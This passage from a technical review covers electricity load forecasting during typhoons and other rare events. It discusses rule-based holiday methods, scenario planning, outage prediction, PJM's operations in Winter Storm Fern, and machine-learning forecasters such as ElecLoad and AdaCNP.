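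Three similar days can still give a useful forecast. If the ratio of storm load to normal load varies between similar storms with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, a forecast from the average of three has a typical error of about 7% of normal load. That would be a large error on an ordinary day, but it is much smaller than the 24% error of the temperature-only model in the earlier example.

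If no past day meets every condition, the forecaster has to drop some. Season is a sensible one to drop first, because scaling to current load already accounts for part of its effect. The exact weekday can go next. The forecaster should keep the warning level and the distinction between working days and weekends as long as possible, because they indicate whether people are at work.

When no suitable past day is left, the forecaster can use the ratio from a neighbouring city that has had a similar storm, or build a scenario from its parts. Evidence from French holidays suggests that using last Sunday's load works badly, even though offices were closed then too.

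### Rules for public holidays in Britain and France

Public holidays are the best-documented test of rule-based forecasting. They close workplaces, as typhoons do, and they come round every year.

Arora and Taylor (2013), in *Short-term Forecasting of Anomalous Load Using Rule-based Triple Seasonal Methods*, tested rules on half-hourly load for Great Britain. They fitted their models to the years 2001 to 2008 and scored them on the 18 special days of 2009, which included the days around Christmas. The models use past load and no weather data. On an ordinary day, they use load from the previous half-hours, the day before, the week before and the same week a year before. On a special day, a rule replaces the load from a year before with load from a chosen special day in the past. The model then uses that day's departure from normal load to estimate how far load will depart from normal on the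 day being forecast.

Arora and Taylor compared four ways of choosing the past day. The best one overall used the most recent occurrence of the same holiday that fell on the same part of the week, weekday or weekend, as this year's. For the days around Christmas, it also distinguished days before the holiday from days after it, and single working days between a holiday and a weekend from other days. With three of the four types of model, this rule roughly halved the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) on special days and hardly changed accuracy on normal days.

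A stricter rule, which required the same day of the week, produced poor forecasts. For New Year's Day 2008, a Tuesday, the most recent match was in 2002. To avoid such long gaps, the rule treated all the days around Christmas as alike, and Arora and Taylor suspect that this pooling was the cause. A typhoon rule could fail in the same way if it grouped direct hits with near misses to get a larger sample.

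France has more kinds of special day, including many Fridays and Mondays that people take off to make a long weekend. For Arora and Taylor (2018), in *Rule-based Autoregressive Moving Average Models for Forecasting Load on Special Days*, this meant sorting the special days into seven categories. They again tested the models on 2009, which had 24 special days. These are the errors on those days for forecasts made 22 to 24 hours ahead:

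| Method | MAPE |
|---|---|
| Copy the most recent Sunday | 11.71% |
| Copy the same special day last year | 10.65% |
| Copy the most recent special day that matches on weekday or weekend | 10.25% |
| Statistical model with no allowance for special days | 7.29% |
| Same model with markers for hours that were unusual last year | 7.08% |
| Same model with the rule | 3.22% |

Most of the improvement came from combining the past day with current load in a model, rather than from choosing a good past day. The method with the 10.25% error chooses days in much the same way as the rule, but it copies their load unchanged. The type of model also affected the error, which was 6.90% when the rule was used with exponential smoothing and 6.69% with a neural network.

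Even with eight years of French records, some days had no match. The Monday before Bastille Day in 2009 fell between a weekend and the holiday, and the records contained no earlier Monday like it, so Arora and Taylor used the Friday after Bastille Day in 2005. The Assumption holiday fell on a Saturday in 2009 for the first time in the data, so they used the 2008 holiday, which fell on a Friday.

These gains may not carry over to typhoons. Forecasters know the date of a holiday years ahead, and it lasts all day, whereas a typhoon closure can begin at 2 p.m. and end at an unannounced hour. Both studies also used only one test year. For further work, Arora and Taylor suggest using different past days for different hours of the same special day, which would suit typhoons well. A forecaster could then take the morning from an ordinary weekday, the afternoon from a past closure and the night from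 a storm that arrived at the same hour.

### The Korean study of weekends near typhoons

A typhoon can spoil the forecast for the following weekend, because a model that relies on recent load carries the storm's low load readings forward. *A Scheme for Reducing Load Forecast Error During Weekends Near Typhoon Hit* (박 and 송, 2009) presents a correction designed for Korea, based on how many megawatts daily load changes for each degree of temperature.

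For example, suppose the storm cooled Thursday and Friday to 24°C, Saturday will be 29°C, and each degree adds 400 MW. Forecasters who start from the load on the cool days need to add 5 × 400 = 2,000 MW for the warmer weather and subtract the usual weekend reduction.

박 and 송 tested the method on 14 years of actual load. They report in their abstract that it "considerably improves" accuracy, but give no error figures there. Weekends are also an easier case, because most offices are closed anyway and temperature probably accounts for more of the storm's effect. On a working day, a temperature correction would miss the effect of offices closing for the storm.

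Korea's grid operator, the Korea Power Exchange, still uses a special-day method alongside machine learning. *Development of Electricity Demand Forecasting System in Korea* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines XGBoost and other models with a "relative coefficient method" for special days. The method's inclusion suggests that the operator did not expect machine learning alone to handle special days, though it is unclear whether the method also covers typhoons.

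### Triggering a rule with a warning or closure order

A typhoon rule needs a trigger that staff can check without argument. An official warning or closure order is better than a wind reading, because workplaces can close most of a day before the strong wind arrives. A simple set of rules might look like this:

| Trigger | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| A closure is likely tomorrow but not yet certain | Prepare scenarios with and without it |
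| Authorities order workplaces to close | Use the closed-day curve from the closing time |
| The utility reports disconnected districts | Reduce each district's forecast by the share without power |
| Authorities announce a reopening time | Return to the normal curve from that time, less any remaining outages |

If only some districts close, the rule should apply to their share of the load. In the earlier example, load before outages was 9,200 MW with offices open and 7,820 MW with offices closed, a difference of 1,380 MW. If the closed districts normally account for 60% of that difference, the reduction is 828 MW and the forecast is 8,372 MW.

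The same calculation can mislead if the 60% is a probability. If there is a 60% chance that the whole city will close, the average outcome is 8,372 MW, but load will probably be near 7,820 MW if the city closes or 9,200 MW if it stays open. This uncertainty is common because authorities often announce closures after the forecast deadline, and it is the main reason to prepare scenarios.

### Building scenarios

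A scenario describes one course of events and gives its load curve. For a typhoon, the forecaster can start from the storm's track, decide what authorities would do on that track, and then estimate the outages. Here are three invented scenarios for the same city at 3 p.m., starting from a normal load of 10,000 MW:

| Scenario | Calculation | Load, rounded (MW) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hit: 8% less load from cooling, 15% from closures, 5% from outages | 10,000 × 0.92 × 0.85 × 0.95 | 7,400 | 0.5 |
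| Near miss: 4% from cooling, 15% from closures | 10,000 × 0.96 × 0.85 | 8,200 | 0.3 |
| Storm turns away: 2% from cooling, offices open | 10,000 × 0.98 | 9,800 | 0.2 |

The probabilities can come from a set of weather forecasts. If 25 of 50 forecast tracks cross the city, 15 pass nearby and 10 turn away, the probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, as in the table. Forecasters may want to give extra weight to the scenario where the typhoon turns away, since some weather models predict sudden turns poorly.

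Zimmermann and Ziel use a more elaborate version of this approach for 24 European countries. They simulate many possible paths for temperature and economic conditions, and a load model turns each one into a complete hourly load curve. The simulated temperatures are correlated between countries, so a cold spell can raise load in several of them at once. They forecast weeks to a year ahead, but an operator could use the same method for the next day with a set of storm tracks.

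Forecasters should keep the load curve for each scenario separate rather than average them. Suppose load drops by 2,000 MW at noon if the storm arrives early and at 6 p.m. if it arrives late. The average of the two curves shows a 1,000 MW drop at both times, which would happen in neither case. An operator who planned from the average would prepare for a drop only half as large as the real one.

### Predicting the outages with STO-CAST

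Outages are the hardest part of a typhoon scenario to estimate from past load, but a separate model can estimate them. *From Forecast to Action* presents STO-CAST, a neural network that predicts outages in China's Zhejiang province hour by hour in 4 km by 4 km squares.

For each square, the network receives wind, rain and distance from the storm's centre for the past six hours and the next six, along with the outages of the past six hours. It also receives terrain, land use and the number of transformers (devices that reduce voltage for a group of homes or a business). It predicts how many transformers will lose supply in each of the next six hours. In its short-term mode, it receives new outage reports every six hours. In its long-term mode, it uses its own predictions as input and can predict up to 60 hours ahead, the limit of the weather forecast.

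Researchers at Zhejiang University and their colleagues had data on four typhoons. They trained the network on three and tested it on the fourth, then repeated this for each storm. The storms differed greatly in the share of the province's 213,291 transformers that lost supply:

| Typhoon | Transformers that lost supply | Share of all transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Lekima, 2019 | 63,258 | 30% |
| Hagupit, 2020 | 25,173 | 12% |
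| Muifa, 2022 | 9,057 | 4% |
| Chanthu, 2021 (no landfall) | 3,119 | 1.5% |

For Muifa, the researchers predicted outages for the 24 hours from 1 a.m. on 14 September, the day of landfall. When they gave the network the observed weather, it accounted for 73% of the variation in outages between squares (an R² of 0.73). It did worse with the actual weather forecast, predicting heavy outages around Taizhou, where the severe weather did not occur.

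The short-term mode corrected much of that mistake as new reports arrived. After 24 hours, its average count of outages was still about 31% too low with forecast weather, but only 2.5% too high with observed weather. The researchers attribute 68.5% of the short-term mode's error to the weather forecasts and the rest to the network.

STO-CAST predicts how many transformers will lose supply, so a load forecaster has to convert its output into megawatts. Suppose a city has 20,000 transformers and a load of 7,820 MW after closures, an average of 0.391 MW per transformer. If 1,000 transformers lose supply, load falls by about 391 MW. The conversion is more accurate when done square by square, because the load per transformer varies from place to place.

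A 31% error in the outage count would change this forecast by only about 120 MW. In a storm like Lekima, with 30% of transformers out, the same percentage error would exceed 700 MW. The network is also likely to be least reliable in that kind of storm. It somewhat underestimated the worst-hit areas in Lekima and Hagupit, the two most damaging storms, and overestimated outages in Chanthu, the mildest. It was trained on only three storms each time, so it had little basis for predicting one outside their range. A forecaster could allow for this by running the network on several weather forecasts and adding a scenario with more outages than any of those runs produces.

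STO-CAST's training data count a transformer as out until the end of the storm record, even if crews reconnected it after an hour. The model can therefore help predict the fall in load but not the recovery. The utility's repair schedule is a better source for predicting the recovery.

### The cheapest plan

Scenarios leave the operator with several possible loads, but it still has to decide how much generation to prepare. In the three typhoon scenarios above, the average load is

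0.5 × 7,400 + 0.3 × 8,200 + 0.2 × 9,800 = 8,120 MW

This is the best single forecast for minimizing squared error, but it would be a risky generation plan. If the storm turned away, the operator would be 1,680 MW short.

Suppose that each missing megawatt costs nine units and each surplus megawatt costs one, the same ratio as in the earlier example of forecasting high on purpose. The cheapest level to plan for is again the one that load has a 90% chance of staying below, which statisticians call the 0.9 quantile. To see why, let *F* be the probability that load will be no higher than the generation already prepared. One more megawatt has a probability *F* of being surplus, which costs one unit, and a probability 1 − *F* of preventing a shortage, which saves nine. It is worth adding as long as

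9 × (1 − *F*) > *F*, or *F* < 0.9

In the typhoon scenarios, 7,400 MW is enough with probability 0.5, 8,200 MW with probability 0.8 and 9,800 MW with probability 1. The cheapest plan is therefore 9,800 MW, as the expected costs confirm:

| Generation prepared (MW) | Cost of surplus | Cost of shortage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,400 | 0 | 9 × (0.3 × 800 + 0.2 × 2,400) = 6,480 | 6,480 |
| 8,120 | 0.5 × 720 = 360 | 9 × (0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 1,680) = 3,240 | 3,600 |
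| 8,200 | 0.5 × 800 = 400 | 9 × 0.2 × 1,600 = 2,880 | 3,280 |
| 9,800 | 0.5 × 2,400 + 0.3 × 1,600 = 1,680 | 0 | 1,680 |

The operator should prepare for the least likely scenario, even though load will be at least 1,600 MW lower than in that scenario four times out of five. It should still publish 8,120 MW, or preferably all three scenarios, as its forecast, so that reviewers can later distinguish the forecast from the safety margin.

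The cheapest plan depends on rough estimates. It would be 8,200 MW if the chance of the storm turning away were below 10%, or if a missing megawatt cost less than four times as much as a surplus one. Operators rarely know this cost ratio well. 류, then head of demand forecasting at the Korea Power Exchange, describes the costs of both kinds of error in *2014년 여름철 전력수요예측 정확도 향상 방안*. Forecasting too high raises market prices and the cost of paying customers to use less, while forecasting too low puts supply at risk and raises payments to plants that have to run outside the market schedule.

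### When surplus generation is the danger

The calculation above assumes that every surplus megawatt costs the same, which stops being true when load is very low. Most large plants cannot run below a minimum output. If the operator has started 9,800 MW of plants that can't go below 45% of their capacity, those plants will produce at least 4,410 MW. If the storm then hits at night and load falls to 3,800 MW, the operator has 610 MW too much. Unless it exports the surplus, stores it or shuts plants down, the frequency will rise. Lightly loaded power lines also tend to push up the voltage, which can damage equipment.

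A plant that shuts down at 3 a.m. may not be able to restart by morning, when the city starts to reopen. The operator therefore has to check its plan against the hour of lowest demand in the lowest scenario as well as the highest peak.

Fast-starting plants ease the conflict because they can stay off until they are needed. Suppose it costs 0.3 units to keep a megawatt of fast gas turbines ready. The operator could run 7,400 MW of ordinary plants and hold 2,400 MW of turbines in reserve for 0.3 × 2,400 = 720 units, less than half the cost of the cheapest plan in the table. This excludes the cost of starting the turbines if the storm turns away. The plan works only if the operator has that many turbines and they start when called, which many of PJM's did not do in Winter Storm Elliott.

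### Advance scheduling in Winter Storm Fern

PJM prepared for a severe outcome in Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, mostly because it doubted that its power plants would start. Before the day-ahead market had chosen any plants, PJM ordered some to run, a practice Romero Luna calls advanced scheduling. PJM had done the same in the winter storms of January 2024 and January 2025.

Because of the gas market's timetable, PJM had until 9 a.m. on Friday 23 January to make all its commitments for the period from 10 a.m. on Saturday 24 January to 10 a.m. on Tuesday 27 January. It expected load to peak at 8 a.m. on the Tuesday, 95 hours after that deadline. The forecast for that hour was more than 5% too high, but by the time the temperature forecasts had improved, PJM could no longer undo the weekend's commitments.

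Cold was the other reason to start plants early. According to a 2025 survey that Romero Luna cites, about 9,000 MW of plants in the region cannot start reliably at temperatures between 10 and 20°F, but only about 4,000 MW cannot keep running. So a plant that is already running when the cold arrives is more dependable than one that still has to start. PJM did not schedule gas plants in advance for the milder cold spell of 16 to 21 January, when it expected few plants to reach their temperature limits.

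PJM also saved fuel for the expected peak. On the evening of 24 January, it asked owners of oil-fired turbines with 32 hours of fuel or less to hold them back for emergencies over the next two days. Owners held back about 90 units, totalling 5,000 MW. Romero Luna understood the reason but objected that PJM's market rules do not allow owners to withhold plants just to conserve fuel. Over the ten days from 24 January, PJM carried an average of 9,981 MW of reserves available within 30 minutes.

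Romero Luna credits PJM's more cautious practices since Elliott with a drastic fall in outages caused by fuel problems. The practices probably helped, because plant owners who know on Friday that they will run on Tuesday can buy gas in advance. But more gas was also available during Fern, when production in the northeastern United States fell by about 5%, compared with about 30% during Elliott. PJM attributes the improvement to better winter preparation by gas producers. Nobody has published an estimate of how many plants would have failed in Fern without the early orders.

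The cost of the early orders is also unknown, because the $805 million in uplift payments had several causes. About $247 million of that went to 51 units in the Chicago area.

### Starting and ending an override

PJM decides when its emergency measures apply and publishes their start and end times. On 22 January it announced that "conservative operations", the status under which it scheduled plants early, would run from the start of 24 January to the end of 2 February. The rules for choosing those plants are less clear, and Romero Luna reports that PJM and its market monitor are working to define and document the process. The monitor's alternative would require plants that cannot start within the day-ahead market's timetable to be running whenever a PJM alert is in force.

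An override of the load forecast needs similar limits. For example, the shift supervisor could start it without waiting for a meeting when an agreed trigger occurs, such as a closure order. The forecasting team would check it at every forecast update, and it would lapse after 24 hours unless someone renewed it. Without an expiry time, a typhoon curve could stay in use after offices reopen and make the forecast too low on the first normal morning. The override should end when workplaces reopen and power returns, since load can stay low for days after the wind drops.

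An override's effects continue for a time after the operator ends it. During Fern, gas pipeline restrictions led to exceptions from the normal minimum running times for about 13,900 MW of plants. If the operator finds that its scenario was wrong, it may still have to keep such plants running for a day or more, and it needs to allow for their output in the next forecast period.

There is little evidence on how overrides perform in typhoons. The British and French tests cover public holidays, 박 and 송 deal with weekends, and the STO-CAST tests measure outages instead of load. An operator could begin to collect this evidence by running its ordinary model during every override and publishing the errors of both forecasts afterwards, including for storms that turned away.

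## Models designed for rare events

A typhoon rule or scenario relies on staff to choose the past storms and set the percentages. Some researchers have tried to build that judgement into the load model. Their models give more weight to relevant past days, use warnings and news as inputs, update as new readings arrive, or penalize physically implausible forecasts. The main studies report no separate results for typhoons, and none describes a grid operator using the model in daily operation. *EWELD*, the record of electricity use by businesses in southern China, includes typhoon days, but none of these studies used it.

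### Weighting the relevant past days

AdaCNP, which Hu and colleagues presented in February 2026, resembles an automated search for similar days. It builds on the conditional neural process, a type of neural network that forecasts from a set of past cases. The network converts the weather, calendar and load of each past case into a list of numbers, averages the lists, and combines the average with tomorrow's inputs to produce a forecast and a range. If one of 100 past cases is a severely cold day, that day contributes only 1% of the average, even when tomorrow will be just as cold.

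AdaCNP replaces the equal average with a weighted one. It gives each past case *i* a score *s*ᵢ for its relevance to tomorrow and converts the scores into weights:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ/τ)

The sum covers all the past cases, so the weights add up to one. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores. Suppose the cold day scores 5 and the other 99 days score 0. With τ = 1, the cold day gets 60% of the weight, and with τ = 2 it gets 11%. With τ = 0.5 it gets more than 99%, so the forecast would also reflect anything unusual about that one day.

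In a standard distance check, the operator decides how much weight to give each input. AdaCNP learns these weights during training, based on which past cases improve its forecasts. It still needs at least one relevant case in the record.

Hu and colleagues tested the model on days whose load curves stood out from those of the surrounding two weeks, so the test days did not necessarily have storms.

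One dataset covers eight years of PJM load. The inputs were the previous day's load and temperature, the calendar and a temperature forecast for the next day, though Hu and colleagues do not say where that forecast came from. They call the other dataset ISO-NE, but it contains a North American utility's load from 1985 to 1992, before ISO New England existed. These are the mean squared errors on extreme days, in scaled units:

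| Data | AdaCNP | Equal weights | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 0.95 | 0.99 | 4% |
| Utility, 1985–1992 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 9% |

Hu and colleagues report that their model's squared error on the older utility data was 22% below that of the strongest rival, but their published figures allow a reduction of at most about 17%, even after accounting for rounding. The closest match to the reported 22% is a 21% reduction on the PJM data, against one of the weaker rivals. The reduction against the strongest rival on PJM is 4%, which is smaller than the spread in either model's results.

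Improvements look larger when measured in squared error than in megawatts. A 22% reduction in squared error would cut a typical forecast error from 8% to about 7.1%, and a 4% reduction would cut it to about 7.8%.

A test on synthetic data also suggests that the weighting adds little. Hu and colleagues generated data that follow a straight line up to a threshold and a wave beyond it. AdaCNP's squared error was only 1% lower than with equal weights, even though weighting should help most with an abrupt change like this. Both tests compared AdaCNP with other neural processes and a related statistical method. Operators would learn more from a comparison with XGBoost or with a forecaster's own choice of similar day.

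### Forecasting from warnings and news

Ordinary load models lack the information in a closure order. In *ElecLoad*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to forecast load from recent readings, numerical inputs such as temperature, and written descriptions of events.

ElecLoad identifies which events could affect the load, when their effects would start and end, and whether those effects would reinforce or offset each other. It then forecasts the whole period at once or splits it into up to four segments at the points where the effects change. For a typhoon, these points might be closing time, landfall and reopening. ElecLoad forecasts each segment separately, checks the combined curve against the event descriptions, revises it up to twice and adjusts the joins between segments.

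The PJM test has 112 day-ahead cases from January 2025 to July 2026. The event text came from National Weather Service alerts and PJM's own emergency alerts. Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with a version that received no event text:

| Events described | Cases | WAPE with text | WAPE without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 2.63% | 2.41% |
| One relevant event | 33 | 3.12% | 3.57% |
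| Several relevant events | 28 | 3.69% | 4.63% |
| Irrelevant events only | 16 | 3.26% | 3.83% |

With several events, the text reduced the error by about a fifth. On an average load of 100,000 MW, that is 940 MW.

The row with no events gives a rough idea of how much the results can vary for reasons unrelated to events. Those cases had no event text to remove, so both versions should have received the same inputs, and the gap of 0.22 percentage points between them must have another cause, such as differences in training. The gain with several events is about four times that gap.

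The row with irrelevant events is harder to explain, because removing warnings unrelated to the next day's load should not make the forecast worse. Yet it raised the error by 0.57 points, more than removing a single relevant alert did. Some of those PJM alerts may have contained useful information, but the error also rose, from 5.49% to 8.02%, in a separate test that removed artificial events designed to have no effect on load. A system trained with event text may therefore forecast worse without it, regardless of the text's content. If so, the comparison overstates how much the information in the alerts improves the forecast.

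*Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?* (2026) found that adding counts related to news articles lowered the error of electricity price forecasts in Australia by 3.6%. Using a language model to extract the articles' content brought no further improvement. Prices behave differently from load, and the test covered only 135 days. Still, a count of active alerts might account for part of ElecLoad's gain. Zhang and colleagues did not include one among the rival methods, and doing so would help settle this.

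### Artificial events in the ElecLoad test

Zhang and colleagues tested ElecLoad on load records from a 2014 forecasting competition, after altering the load in most of the test cases to imitate events. A simulated commercial closure, for example, lowers load by about 10% for 6 or 12 hours. A simulated demand response programme lowers it by about 20%, and half of the reduction is added back later. ElecLoad's WAPE on the competition data was 6.68%, compared with 8.18% for the best competing model.

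The artificial cases also test how well the system handles overlapping events, which matter in typhoons. If a closure removes 10% of a 100 MW load and demand response removes 20% of what is left, the load falls to 72 MW, not the 70 MW you would get by adding the percentages. ElecLoad's average error in estimating such interactions was 0.57% of load, compared with 1.12% when it always forecast the whole period at once.

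These results show that ElecLoad can learn effects that follow a formula, but forecasters have no formula for the effect of a real closure order. They know when offices will close but not whether load will fall by 5% or 15%, and only records of real closures can narrow that range.

### Results on an unfamiliar grid

Texas is a stricter test because Zhang and colleagues did not train ElecLoad on ERCOT data. They also tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3, general time-series models trained on large datasets from many fields. Both models can forecast an unfamiliar series without further training. They use numbers, such as past load and temperature, but not event text.

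| Model | WAPE on PJM | WAPE on ERCOT |
|---|---|---|
| ElecLoad | 3.13% | 4.33% |
| TimesFM-3 | 3.43% | 3.99% |
| Chronos-2 | 3.61% | 4.28% |
| NACF | 5.92% | 11.19% |

ElecLoad was the most accurate of the four on PJM but less accurate than both general models on ERCOT. Its advantage may depend on having learned how a particular grid's load responds to its alerts. A city with few recorded typhoons could provide little data for that training. The ERCOT cases date from February 2021 to August 2026, a period that includes Winter Storm Uri and Hurricane Beryl, but Zhang and colleagues give no separate score for either storm.

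None of these models clearly improves on what operators already have. PJM's forecast had an average error of 1.0% to 1.8% in every month with available figures from October 2025 to July 2026. ElecLoad's error was 2.63% even on days without events. The comparison is rough, because the days and forecast times differ and PJM's staff adjust its forecast by hand. The event text might be more useful for correcting the operator's forecast than for replacing it.

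Zhang and colleagues limited the event text to announcements available when each forecast was made, and they describe the temperatures in the competition data as weather forecasts, not later observations. This makes the test more realistic than most. Like a human forecaster, the system cannot use closure notices that arrive after the forecast is fixed.

### Forecasting with and without an event

NACF (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also uses news. According to Zhang and colleagues, a language model first converts articles into structured event descriptions. A neural network then combines their meaning and publication times with past load and other inputs. It can forecast load with the events, without them, and with hypothetical events.

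The difference between two such forecasts is the estimated effect of the event, like the 1,380 MW effect of closures in the earlier typhoon example. An operator could use both forecasts as scenarios while waiting for the city's decision. But only one of the two outcomes happens, so nobody can check the estimated effect directly.

NACF's large errors in the table come from a rival team's test, in which the model may have had less suitable data than its developers intended. The errors are a reason for caution about NACF, but the test was not a full assessment of it. *GRAFT* (2025) presents another load model that uses news, social media and policy documents. The model can show which text influenced which hours of the forecast, which could help staff spot a forecast based on an outdated or irrelevant notice.

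### General models and poor weather forecasts

General models have done well in recent comparisons on energy data. In *FETS Benchmark* (2026), Chronos-2 with inputs such as weather had the best average rank, well ahead of XGBoost. But *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that models trained from scratch could be slightly more accurate with plenty of data. Those tests used weather data reconstructed after the event, so the models would be less accurate in operation.

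Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, measured how much worse the forecasts become when the inputs for the next day are wrong. They added random errors to the inputs, scaled to the typical error of a simple statistical forecast. These are the results for New England, with Chronos-2 after extra training on the region's data and TimesNet, a neural network trained only on that data:

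| Inputs for the next day | Chronos-2 MAPE | TimesNet MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23% | 4.02% |
| Exact | 1.67% | 1.91% |
| Typical errors | 2.46% | 2.19% |
| Errors five times as large | 7.29% | 5.17% |

Chronos-2 performed better than the other model when the inputs were exact, but not once input errors reached a typical size. With very large errors, both models did worse than they had with no information about the next day. An operator that doubts the weather forecast could therefore run a model with and without the forecast and compare the results.

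The New England inputs also included the grid operator's day-ahead demand estimate, so the 1.67% does not measure how accurate a model would be using only weather and past load. The random errors were independent from hour to hour, unlike those caused by a late cold front. Kaljevic and colleagues did not test extreme events separately.

A general model trained on many grids could, in principle, learn from storms that a single operator has never faced, but none of these comparisons shows whether that happens.

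### Updating as readings arrive

Another approach is to adjust the model automatically as its errors appear. The best-documented test was during the COVID-19 lockdown in France, which closed workplaces, as a typhoon does, but lasted eight weeks.

*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) started from a generalized additive model, which adds up a smooth curve for each input. This is the main type of load model at the French power company EDF, where all three work. The model's error rose from 1.39% before the lockdown to 4.83% in the first month, and experts had to correct such forecasts by hand.

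Obst and colleagues then used a Kalman filter to adjust the model. The filter multiplies each curve by a factor and changes the factors after every reading, in proportion to the latest error. It makes larger changes when the factors are more uncertain. In one version, they marked the start of the lockdown as a break, which suddenly increased this uncertainty and made the filter adjust faster. Adding the break reduced the filter's error in the first month from 3.66% to 2.73%. Much of the gain therefore depended on people knowing when the lockdown had begun.

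They also tried transferring experience from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. They measured how the Italian model had to change and applied the same changes, scaled to French demand, from the first day. The root-mean-square errors show how the value of each method depends on time:

| Method | First two days (MW) | First month (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3,005 | 2,961 |
| Kalman filter with a marked break | 2,674 | 1,902 |
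| Changes transferred from Italy | 1,984 | 2,364 |

Updating reduced the error by 36% over the month but by only 11% in the first two days. The Italian changes reduced it by 34% in those two days, then became less useful as Italy's demand recovered sooner than France's. The first two days matter most for a two-day typhoon, and those results suggest that records from a city that has already had a similar storm would help more than fast updating, although two days of one lockdown are weak evidence. Both columns also make the models look more accurate than they would be in day-ahead use, because the tests used observed temperatures rather than forecasts.

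### Weighting several models

An operator can also run several models at once and shift weight toward those with the smallest recent errors. Obst and colleagues combined 12 forecasts this way and reduced the first month's error to 2.54%. One of the 12 treated every day as a Saturday. It was the least accurate on its own, with an error of 6.09%, but removing it raised the combined error to 3.01%. The other forecasts were mostly too high and this one was too low, so the errors partly cancelled.

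An ordinary weighted average cannot correct an error that all the models share. If they forecast between 58,000 and 62,000 MW and the load is 52,000 MW, no average of them will fall below 58,000 MW. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (Wang, Goude and Yao, 2026) adds corrections that can take the forecast outside that range. Each correction is a regression of actual load on the models' forecasts. The regressions discount older days at different rates, and those that have been more accurate get more weight.

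Over the 56 days of the French lockdown, this method had a root-mean-square error of 1,086 MW, compared with 2,453 MW for the weighted average alone. The method used no information about the lockdown itself.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much such information improves forecasts from TabICL, a general model for data in tables. When they added an index of how strict the government's restrictions were, the model's error during the lockdown fell by more than 60%, from 2,944 MW to 1,133 MW. This supports giving load models a similar input describing closures during typhoons.

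The tests used observed temperatures and made each update with the previous day's full load. An operator that sets tomorrow's forecast this evening does not yet have tomorrow's temperatures or today's full load. The corrections also depend on the models making different errors. On two other datasets, where the models' errors were very similar, the improvement was below 0.5%.

*Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (Ziel, 2021) describes a more realistic test. Competitors forecast one city's load every day for 30 days in early 2021, 17 to 40 hours ahead, using real weather forecasts. Ziel came third with a weighted combination of models trained on periods from four weeks to about three years. In one example, combining five of these models gave an error about 10% lower than that of the best single model. The lockdown was ten months old by then,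 so the test shows that weighting works for lingering changes in demand, but it didn't cover the first days of a disruption.

### Why a short storm is a poor fit for updating

The models' weights can take longer to adjust than a storm lasts. Suppose an operator adds a typhoon model to its pool. On ordinary days, the typhoon model's error is 12% and the usual model's is 2%. During a typhoon, the typhoon model's error is 4% and the usual model's is 24%. A simple rule sets the weights by comparing the models' total errors. After 30 ordinary days, the typhoon model's total is 300 percentage points higher. Each storm day narrows the gap by 20 points, so closing it would take 15 storm days.

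Forgetting old errors speeds up the adjustment, but makes the forecast less stable in quiet periods. The shortest memory that Wang and colleagues tested was 20 days, which gives each new day about 5% of the total weight and the last two days together just under 10%. If a forecast is 2,000 MW too high on both days of a storm, a correction based on the weighted average error would lower the third day's forecast by about 195 MW. If demand is back to normal by then, the correction makes the forecast too low. Wang and colleagues' regressions can adjust faster than this simple average, but even in the lockdown the best single memory was nominally 44 days.

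Hourly updates would react sooner, but by then the operator would already have scheduled most of its plants. The pandemic studies suggest a way round the delay. Obst and colleagues added the Saturday model only when the lockdown began and immediately gave it one-twelfth of the weight, so poor forecasts on ordinary days had not already lowered its weight. An operator could add a typhoon model in the same way when the authorities order workplaces to close, though a person or an agreed rule would still have to trigger the addition.

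### Physical limits on the forecast

The last approach penalizes a model in training when its forecasts break a known pattern. Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*, combined two neural networks for ERCOT's load and trained each to minimize

squared error + 0.1 × curve penalty + 0.05 × ramp penalty

The curve penalty applies when a forecast is too far from the usual load at that temperature. Below 18.5°C, the usual load in megawatts is

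*D*(*T*) = 47.2*T*² − 1,560.6*T* + 51,230

At −10°C this gives about 71,600 MW. If the permitted band were 6,000 MW on either side, a forecast of 80,000 MW would be about 2,400 MW outside it, and the penalty would grow with the square of that distance. The ramp penalty applies when the forecast changes by more than about 4,800 MW from one hour to the next.

Abubakkar and colleagues selected the 142 hours of 2024 and 2025 in which load was furthest from its typical level that month. In those hours, the two penalties together reduced the root-mean-square error from 1,861 to 1,587 MW, or 14.7%. The mean absolute percentage error was 2.07% in those hours and 1.18% over the whole period. They mention an Arctic outbreak, a heat wave and a cold snap in the test period. Hurricane Beryl also occurred in that period, but they report no result for it.

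These errors are for forecasts of the next hour, made with weather readings from three Texas stations. They are weak evidence of day-ahead accuracy, because load usually changes little in an hour.

The training data cover 2018 to 2022 and include Winter Storm Uri, so the test does not show how the model would perform in colder weather than it was trained on. Uri also distorts the training data, because the metered load leaves out the demand of customers ERCOT cut off. Abubakkar and colleagues describe no correction for this, though the curve may partly offset it. At −14°C, about the lowest temperature in the data, the curve gives 82,300 MW, which is above the 76,819 MW peak in ERCOT's backcast for Uri and far above the metered load.

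The same penalties could do harm in a typhoon, because they are based on how load has usually behaved, not on laws of physics. In the earlier example, the temperature alone implied a load of 9,200 MW, but closures and outages reduced it to 7,429 MW. A band of 1,000 MW either side of the temperature-based estimate would penalize the correct forecast. The ramp limit is the change that 99.5% of past hours stayed below, so load exceeds it in about 44 hours a year. A storm that cuts power to a large city could easily cause such a change. An operator could avoid both problems by applying the penalties to latent demand with offices open, then subtracting closures and outages.

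### Explaining a forecast to the control room

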